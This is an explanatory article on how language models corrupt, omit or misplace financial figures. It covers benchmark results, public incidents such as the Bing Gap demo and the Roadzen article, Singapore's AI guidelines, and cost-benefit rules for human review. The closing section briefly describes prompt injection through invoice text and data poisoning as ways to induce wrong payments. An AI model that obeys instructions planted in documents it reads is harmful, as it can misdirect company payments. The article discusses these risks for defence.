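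The two GPT models scored low mainly because their output was missing text. Their HTML often broke off early, even after He and colleagues allowed much longer outputs. For five models, the paper reports the share of all facts that were missing, and subtraction gives the share that the model wrote incorrectly.

| Model | Correct | Missing | Written incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
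| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 13.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 23.1% | 5.2% |

For numbers alone, GPT-4o omitted 31.4% and GPT-5 omitted 24.0%, which leaves about 9% that each model wrote incorrectly. Some of these may be the correct amount in different notation, because GPT-4o, which was also the judge, had instructions to reject "0.5" where the page has "0.50".

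The scoring is lenient in other respects. The judge had to accept an exact match even if the surrounding words differed, so a role error could pass. A program also overrode the judge's decision whenever two strings matched after it removed commas and currency symbols. As described, that step could accept an answer in which a dollar sign had become a euro sign.

Financial experts also reviewed a sample of pages from six systems and counted those with at least one wrong fact of the marked kinds. Llama 4 Maverick had such an error on 15.7% of about 50 pages. In the full test, pages averaged 11 marked facts, and the model got 3.1% of all facts wrong. If its errors were independent, about 29% of pages would contain at least one. The lower observed share suggests that errors cluster on difficult pages, although the sample is small. Pages that combined tables with paragraphs of text were the hardest,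 and the GPT models made at least one such error on 80% to 100% of them, depending on layout complexity.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often a generative extractor writes names, rather than figures, that do not occur in its source. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models to list the people, organisations and places in a sentence, using about 1,000 sentences from financial agreements. They then tested the models on new agreements, financial news and general posts from Twitter.

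Between 3.6% and 8.2% of the names the models wrote did not appear in the sentence. The group ignored differences in capitals and spacing, so it did not count those format changes as errors. However, it counted slightly altered names and wholly invented ones alike, and the models had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The percentages therefore do not show how often a current large model changes an amount.

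The group also trained a BERT tagger, which cannot alter the text it extracts. On the agreements, it reached an F1 of 70.3%, compared with 46.2% for the larger Qwen model. On unfamiliar financial news, however, the tagger scored 38.3%, compared with 52.1% for Qwen.

The smaller Qwen model's probabilities helped somewhat to identify the names it had invented. Zheng and colleagues ranked the names by the probability the model had given to their tokens. The lowest third contained 61% of the invented names for the agreements and 67% for the tweets, but only 39% for financial news. It would contain about 33% if probability were unrelated to invention.

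### Selecting the right figures

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find a figure in a long document. The researchers took sentences from annual reports filed in 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They hid one figure at a time and asked 16 models to restore it from the neighbouring sentences and the report's tables. The main set has 2,406 hidden figures from 453 companies, and each report section has 19 tables on average.

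About two-thirds of the figures appear in a single table cell, so the model has to select the cell and copy its value. The others require a calculation from one measure at different times, such as revenue growth, or from two measures, such as a profit margin. A further ten figures require three or more measures or several steps. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | All figures | In one cell (1,606) | One measure over time (635) | Two measures (135) |
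|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3% | 84.1% | 80.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.0% |

One of Claude Sonnet 4's published scores is probably a misprint. Its 82.6% on figures over time would give an overall score of about 92%, but the published overall score is 95.6%, which would require about 96% on figures over time.

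The best score may also be close to the highest possible. The group used three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, to classify which hidden figures a reader could work out from the context, and kept only those that all three classified as answerable. In a trial against human experts, 11 of the 287 figures that passed this check turned out to be unanswerable. If the main set has the same share, about 4% of its questions have no proper answer.

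The scoring rounds both figures to the precision of the coarser one before comparing them, which allows more rounding than an accountant would. If the report had $149 million and the model wrote "$100 million", the answer would pass because both round to $100 million. A model can therefore score high on this test even if some of its figures are too rough for a ledger.

*Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which the model does not copy any figures. The test uses the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. Software gives each figure in three excerpts, one per language, a numbered label, and the model answers with those labels, as in the position output described earlier. The model has to find every figure for a given accounting concept, such as revenue, including the amounts for the previous year. On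 average, about 8 of the 41 labelled figures are correct answers.

A separate task tests the model's understanding of the concept. The model receives the same excerpts with the correct figures marked and selects the concept from four options. The table compares results on the two tasks for the eight general models in the main comparison.

| Model | Concept recognised | Exactly the right figures selected | No usable selection |
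|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 99.0% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 98.5% | 67.4% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.3% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4% | 65.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.8% | 65.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 60.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.5% | 57.0% | 34% |

Most errors were omissions. When a model had identified the concept, it still missed at least one figure in 26.6% to 41.9% of cases. The figures the models selected were usually correct, with a precision of at least 88.5% for every model and language. Omissions were more common when there were more figures to find. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed at least one figure in 27.7% of the cases where it had identified the concept and there were three to six correct figures, and in 46.3% of those with seven or more.

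Qian and colleagues give the example of a French company that reports revenue of €280 million this year and €250 million last year. If a model returns only the €280 million, the figure is correct, but the user cannot calculate growth. A check that compares each output figure with its source would not detect the omission.

The two Qwen3.8 models often used up their allowance of 16,384 tokens, which included their reasoning, before they gave an answer. Of the usable answers, about 86% from Qwen3.8-27B and 88% from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were exactly right. The unfinished cases were probably harder than average, so these percentages probably overstate the models' accuracy. Even so, the omissions may depend a lot on how long a model works on the question. The group had switched off reasoning for the commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

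The test also covered the accounting attributes of each figure. Once a leading model had identified a financial figure, it almost always classified it correctly as an amount of money, an amount per share or a number of shares. It also correctly identified whether the figure described a single date or a period at least 98.4% of the time. The models did worse on whether an amount normally belongs on the debit or credit side of the accounts, scoring between 80.6% and 95.7%. Software that used this attribute to enter amounts in a ledger could put a correctly copied figure on the wrong side.

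Selection is even harder when a question covers several documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about 43 companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some questions concern details in one passage, others compare companies, and others follow one company over several years. Three language models judged the answers. The table shows the results for human experts and for GPT-5 with web search, which had the best scores on the comparison and multi-year questions.

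| Verdict | Details | Comparing companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: correct | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5: right as far as it goes, but incomplete | 41.4% | 27.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5: contains an error | 15.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Human experts: correct | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Human experts: contains an error | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

Incomplete answers account for much of the gap between GPT-5's 43% and a perfect score, so the 43% does not mean that most of its answers contained false information. The errors also include mistaken trends and descriptions, so 15.4% is not the rate of wrong figures.

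In one of the paper's examples, a model made a clear role error when asked about a share of revenue that had fallen from 70% to 65% between two years. It reproduced both percentages but swapped the years, turning the fall into a rise. Another model credited one company with another's improvement in cash and used 2021 data in an analysis of 2020.

These results apply when the model receives the relevant passages. In a smaller test with 500 questions of each kind, search software chose five passages for the model to read. GPT-5's best result on detail questions was 26.2%, and Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to evidence the search missed. When such a system gives a wrong figure, a good first check is whether the model received the right passage.

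### Scale and calculation errors

In the hidden-figure test, Zhang and colleagues found that models often selected the right number but lost its scale, for example by writing "$150" for $150 million. Correcting every scale error by Llama 3.3 70B would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%, so about a third of its wrong answers were wrong only in scale.

That model's result in the main test may not reflect its usual performance. It gave the right unit only 42.5% of the time, but in a smaller trial with 300 figures it had done so 95.3% of the time. A problem with the answer format could plausibly explain such a large drop.

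A stronger model could also lose part of a figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on values, at 97.8%, but its overall accuracy was 91.9%. In about 6% of cases, the value and its scale were right but the unit, such as the currency, was missing or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly more values wrong but almost always included the unit, so its overall score was higher. Gemini's omissions may be harmless if a table heading already gives the currency.

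Jiang and colleagues divide numerical mistakes into four classes, which help a user decide what to correct:

- **Precision:** the model rounds wrongly or confuses percentages with basis points.
- **Units and scale:** it confuses millions with billions, one currency with another, or a ratio with an amount.
- **Time:** it uses a figure from the wrong year or quarter.
- **Computation:** it starts from the right figures but uses the wrong formula or makes an arithmetic mistake.

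Invented numbers are a separate class of error. In one example, the model had to calculate a company's current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) for two years. Both amounts were in the balance sheet, but the model made up ratios that changed in the opposite direction from the correct ones.

The counts for these classes are less reliable than the definitions. The group kept a label if any one of the three judging models assigned it, so one model's mistake could add to the count. On questions across several documents, models trained for finance made fewer precision, scale and computation errors than general open models. They also failed to answer many of those questions, so they had fewer chances to make a numerical mistake.

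Calculations with several steps are a different problem from copying, as a case from Zhang and colleagues illustrates. A property fund paid an undisclosed amount for a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. A table gave an ownership share of 18.1% and a corresponding share of the mortgage, $7.2 million. The model had to combine them:

total mortgage = 7.2 ÷ 0.181 ≈ $39.8 million

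money invested = 62.1 − 39.8 = $22.3 million

fund's payment = 0.90 × 22.3 ≈ $20.1 million

The amount in the report is $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and took 90% of the purchase price, which gave $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the steps above and got $20.2 million, but only because it calculated the mortgage as $39.7 million. A more careful division gives $39.8 million, which would have made the final answer wrong by $0.1 million. Gemini's reasoning was still sound, because the table's amounts are themselves rounded.

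On the ten figures of this difficulty in the main set, Gemini got nine right, Claude eight and GPT-4.1 three. Ten questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results are a reason to have the model identify the inputs and use ordinary software for the arithmetic. This also makes it easy to check each input against the source.

### Editing the same document repeatedly

Each test described so far gives a model one chance to make a mistake. When a user repeatedly asks a model to revise the same document, an early error can remain in every later version. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents from 52 fields, including accounting, programming and music.

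They used pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. One document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in order of date.
3. Software compares the result with the original, which it should match.
4. The model receives this result, with any errors, and a different pair of instructions.

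Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. The main test used short documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also received other files on the same topic that it didn't need. The table gives the average similarity to the original across all 52 fields. Its last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the similarity score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
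|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% on average. Large losses in single round trips accounted for about 80% of the total, so a user who found the first few edits perfect would have little assurance about the next one.

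Final scores were lower for longer documents. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% with documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded files from the main test raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

The 25% comes from a score for the whole document, so it is not the share of figures that the models changed. The software splits each document into parts and weights them according to the field. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%, so both a changed quantity of butter and a missing step lower the score. The averages also combine accounting ledgers with weaving patterns and chess games, so they cannot give an error rate for accounts. But Laban and colleagues list earnings statements among the kinds of document that models handled poorly, whereas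 17 of the 19 models could edit Python programs almost without loss.

Some edits to the ledger also involve calculation. One instruction is to convert the amounts to euros, and its counterpart is to convert them back. At an invented rate of €0.90 to the dollar, $10.05 becomes €9.045, which rounds to €9.05 and converts back to $10.06. Rounding could therefore change an amount by one cent without any copying error, unless the document keeps the original amounts or more decimal places.

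Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest mostly kept the right number of items but altered their contents. Counting the entries in a ledger is therefore a less useful check with stronger models. Software can also compare the total before and after a split or merge, since neither should change it, and, better still, compare the individual amounts.

Giving the models tools to read files, write files and run programs did not help. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them. It ran programs to make its edits in only 45% of cases, and in most of the others it wrote out the file itself, so the result is not evidence against having software move the entries. A program that sorts ledger lines by date copies every digit exactly if the model gives it the right instructions.

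### Which errors have become rare

Changed digits are now uncommon in the best systems. By 2026, five of the systems that He and colleagues tested reproduced more than 97% of the numbers on complex page images, and some of their remaining errors were omissions. Current strong models do not have T5's general difficulty with copying, although the 2022 test in which T5 miscopied repeating digits is too different for a direct comparison. An error rate near 1% would still mean about ten wrong facts in every thousand.

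How often scales and currencies are lost depends more on the system. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right unit for 98.7% of hidden figures in 2025, while MinerU2.5 was excellent on digits but failed on nearly half the currency and scale markers. Units therefore need a separate test, even when a system does well on digits.

Errors in selecting figures have persisted longest. In financial summaries from earlier models, figures used in the wrong context outnumbered invented ones, and the October 2026 test still found frequent omissions by models that interpreted the concept correctly. Checking the output with another model does not reliably catch these errors, since the checking models discussed earlier also accepted some figures from the wrong year.

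The published rates go out of date quickly. In the repeated-editing test, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later. Most of the models in this section are older than the October 2026 group, whose commercial models ran without reasoning. A newer model may do much better on the same documents, but a user can only learn its error rate by running it on them.

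## Deciding where a person must check the figures

A user can estimate from an error rate how many figures will be wrong, but the damage depends on where each figure is used next. People usually notice when a figure is missing, but a wrong figure looks like any other number. Once software has copied it into a database, people who use the database no longer see the sentence it came from.

### One wrong profit in a valuation

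Suppose a fictional company's annual report gives an operating profit of $48.0 million, net debt of $100 million and 20 million shares. An analyst values such companies at ten times operating profit, minus net debt.

1. A model extracts the profit but swaps two digits, writing "$84.0 million".
2. Software stores 84,000,000 in a database under the company's name and the year, without the page or the sentence.
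3. A spreadsheet multiplies the profit by ten, subtracts the debt and divides by the number of shares.
4. The analyst's note compares the result with the current share price of $25.

| | Correct profit | Wrong profit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $48.0 million | $84.0 million |
| Ten times profit | $480 million | $840 million |
| After subtracting debt | $380 million | $740 million |
| Value per share | $19 | $37 |
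| Compared with the $25 price | 24% lower | 48% higher |

The profit is overstated by 75%, but the value per share is overstated by 95% because the debt stays the same. The analyst recommends buying a share that they would have rejected using the same method with the correct profit. If the note prints only the $37 and the 48%, a reader can't find the mistake by searching the annual report, since neither number is in it.

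If the model had left the profit out, the spreadsheet would probably have treated the empty cell as zero and calculated a share value of minus $5. The analyst would then have looked for the cause. Omissions are harder to notice in a sum. If one of a company's twelve divisions is missing from a column, the total is too low but looks normal.

A simple precaution is to store the original wording, document name and page number beside each value. The analyst can then get from the spreadsheet to the source in seconds, which also makes later reviews quicker.

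### Wrong figures that reached the public

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated its Bing chatbot by asking it to summarise an earnings report from the clothing company Gap and to compare Gap with its competitor Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked the answers against the companies' reports. The table combines the corrections in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) with those in Brereton's own account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

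| Item | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, sales forecast | growth in the low double digits | decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19%, or 19.4% adjusted |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing overstated both operating margins, so its comparison between them was nearly right. Its figures put Lululemon 14.8 percentage points ahead of Gap, and the true adjusted figures put it 15.5 points ahead. A viewer who judged only whether the comparison seemed reasonable would have found nothing wrong. When Brereton published his analysis the following week, Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period and, according to ABC 17 News, that it had analysed the findings. Brereton could not tell whether some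 of Bing's statements about Gap's outlook came from another document or were invented, so it is unclear how many of the errors were numeric corruption.

A false figure may have moved the share price of Roadzen, an insurance technology company, in August 2025. Roadzen had reported quarterly revenue of $10.9 million, slightly less than the $11.4 million that analysts expected. According to Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data*, the investment website The Motley Fool then published an AI-generated article that put the analysts' estimate at more than $21 million, which made a shortfall of about 4% look like one of about half. Nasdaq.com, AOL and other sites republished the article, and Roadzen's shares fell 10.2% that day. The Motley Fool corrected the article a day later. Roadzen published its own correction the following Monday,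 and by that afternoon its shares were up 11.5% for the day.

Either the article or the company's results may have caused the fall. In a statement quoted by TipRanks, Roadzen said it released its results after the market closed on August 13, so August 14, the day of the article, was also the first full trading day after the results. Quartz does not explain where the $21 million figure came from. A bad entry in a data feed could have produced it, in which case the language model may have copied its source correctly.

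The error also spread in a form that is harder to trace. AllMind AI's *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain*, an item in a news feed, states that revenue missed estimates by 48.7%. Working backwards gives the estimate behind that percentage:

10.9 ÷ (1 − 0.487) ≈ $21.2 million

The percentage fits the false estimate, but someone searching for "$21 million" in order to correct it would not find that sentence.

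A US government review in 2025 produced a much larger set of wrong amounts. An engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, wrote a program to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The program used a language model to extract details such as each contract's total value and then judge whether the department could cancel the contract. The investigative news organisation ProPublica found that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation.

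In a separate analysis of the code, ProPublica describes two causes. Sometimes the model had received an outdated version of the contract that showed a misleadingly large amount. Other times it took an irrelevant number from the page, which is a role error. The model also read only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, acknowledged the errors and said department staff later corrected them.

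The extraction was also unnecessary, because a public database already held the correct values. Counting repeated values would have exposed the problem before anyone read a contract.

News summaries provide weaker evidence about figures. Bloomberg introduced AI-generated summaries of its stories in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen by late March, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One gave the wrong timing for a tariff decision. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards and that journalists could remove any summary before or after publication (The Washington Times, 2025). The published examples of errors involve dates, attributions and a trade union's position, but no wrong amounts.

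In a BBC test from the same period, four chatbots answered questions about 100 of the broadcaster's articles. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 19% of the answers introduced factual errors, which could be wrong numbers, wrong dates or other false statements.

### Binding rules and supervisory guidance

Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each periodic report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. This applies whether an employee or a language model prepared the figures. The Securities and Exchange Commission also requires companies to label figures in XBRL. Sharma and colleagues say this labeling takes a company's experts enormous manual effort, which explains the interest in automating it.

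Guidance, by contrast, sets out what a supervisor expects and leaves much of the method to the firm. On October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. MAS expects institutions to specify who is accountable for AI risks and to manage those risks from a system's development through its use. Institutions can adapt their controls to the size of the risk.

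The guidelines do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert gives a start date of October 7, 2027 for the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and October 7, 2028 for those on controls over an AI system's life cycle. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will also be accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them. A bank that buys an extraction service therefore can't leave responsibility for wrong figures to the supplier.

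More practical advice was already available. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two examples. In March 2026, MAS released a toolkit with case studies from financial institutions. Four days later, a committee of Singapore's banking association published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI. But MAS lets institutions fit their controls to the risk, so each one still has to decide which figures its staff should review.

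### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the loss it prevents is, on average, greater than its cost. If reviewers caught every error, the rule would be:

review if probability of error × loss from the error > cost of review

The probability of an error should be estimated after automatic checks, because software can run those on every figure at almost no cost. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives a starting point for estimating the cost of a person's check. Six finance professionals chose XBRL labels for figures from lists of five and completed about 30 figures an hour. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, that is $2 a figure. Comparing a figure with a source sentence already on the screen should take less time, but searching a long report for that sentence could take more.

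Reviewers also miss errors. The participants in the experiment knew that every list contained the right label, but they did much worse on the figures the model had labelled wrongly. The same figures were apparently difficult for the model and the participants, although the participants had only a general knowledge of XBRL and specialists might have done better. A reviewer who is usually right may therefore still overlook many of the model's mistakes, particularly role errors.

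If reviewers find 80% of the errors, the rule becomes:

0.8 × probability of error × loss > $2

The next table applies it to three uses, with invented probabilities and losses. The loss for the news digest is the cost of publishing a correction, and the loss for the filing is the cost of amending it. The company is assumed to lose the full amount of a wrong payment.

| Figure | Probability of error | Loss | Average loss a review prevents | Review? |
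|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary figure in a news digest | 0.5% | $200 | $0.80 | No |
| Figure in a regulatory filing | 0.1% | $20,000 | $16.00 | Yes |
| Payment instruction | 0.01% | $60,000 | $4.80 | Yes |

The news digest has the highest error rate but is the only one of the three that doesn't justify a review of every figure. Its editors should still review any figure that software can't match to the source. The probability of an error in such a figure might be 10% instead of 0.5%, and a review would then prevent an average loss of $16. At the ordinary rate of 0.5%, a review is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $500.

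The $200 covers only the publisher's own loss. In the Roadzen case, any shareholder who sold because of the false estimate also lost money, and a reader who relied on a wrong figure in the digest would too. A publisher that counts only the cost of a correction will review too little. The calculation should use a much higher loss for figures that could move a share price, such as revenue compared with analysts' estimates.

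For the filing, adding up the savings figure by figure would overstate the benefit, because the company could correct several errors with one amendment. Suppose the filing has 500 figures. Reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours and cost $1,000. If errors are independent, the review would reduce the chance that at least one remains from 39% to about 9.5%:

(0.394 − 0.095) × $20,000 ≈ $6,000

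The review is still worth six times its cost, but it leaves almost a one-in-ten chance of an error, so the company should also run the accounting checks on the final version.

Reviewers can save time by starting with the parts of a document that affect many figures. If a table of 40 amounts has the heading "in thousands", comparing the heading with the source checks the scale of all 40. Reading the amounts one by one without their heading could take more than an hour and miss an error in scale.

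Even a tiny error rate can justify reviewing medical doses. Wang and colleagues name medical misinformation as one danger of mistranslated numbers. If a model changes 2.5 mg to 25 mg, for example, both amounts look like ordinary doses. Suppose the chance of such an error is one in 100,000 and the resulting injury would cost $1 million. A review would prevent an average loss of $8, four times its cost, and this leaves aside whether money is the right measure of an injury.

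### Payments and deliberate errors

At an error rate of 0.01%, reviewing a payment is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds $25,000:

$2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.0001) = $25,000

A company could therefore require a review above that amount, but it should apply the limit to the amount the model wrote. If an invoice is for $500.00 and the model drops the decimal point, the payment instruction will be for $50,000. A limit based on the true amount would let this payment through. A limit based on the written amount would miss the opposite mistake, $500 instead of $50,000, but that mistake is less expensive because the supplier will ask for the rest.

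The limit also depends on how well the company knows its error rate. If it has checked only 3,000 figures and found no errors, it should assume a rate of 0.1%, which lowers the limit to $2,500.

These calculations assume that errors are accidental. Someone who wants to cause an error can choose the document, the amount and the moment, so a rate measured on ordinary invoices no longer applies. Techgoondu (2025) reports that MAS's draft guidelines listed prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks of generative AI. In prompt injection, text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. In data poisoning, someone plants misleading examples in a model's training text, a danger Wang and colleagues had raised for numbers in translation.

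Any figure that triggers a payment therefore needs a check that does not depend on the model or the document it read. Ordinary software can compare the amount, currency and bank account with the company's own purchase order, which existed before the invoice arrived. This costs very little, so the company can also check payments below the review limit, since someone who knew the limit would try to keep a fraudulent payment under it. If there is no purchase order, an employee can call the supplier on a number already on file. A second language model that reads the same invoice is not an independent check, because the text that misled the first model could also mislead the second.
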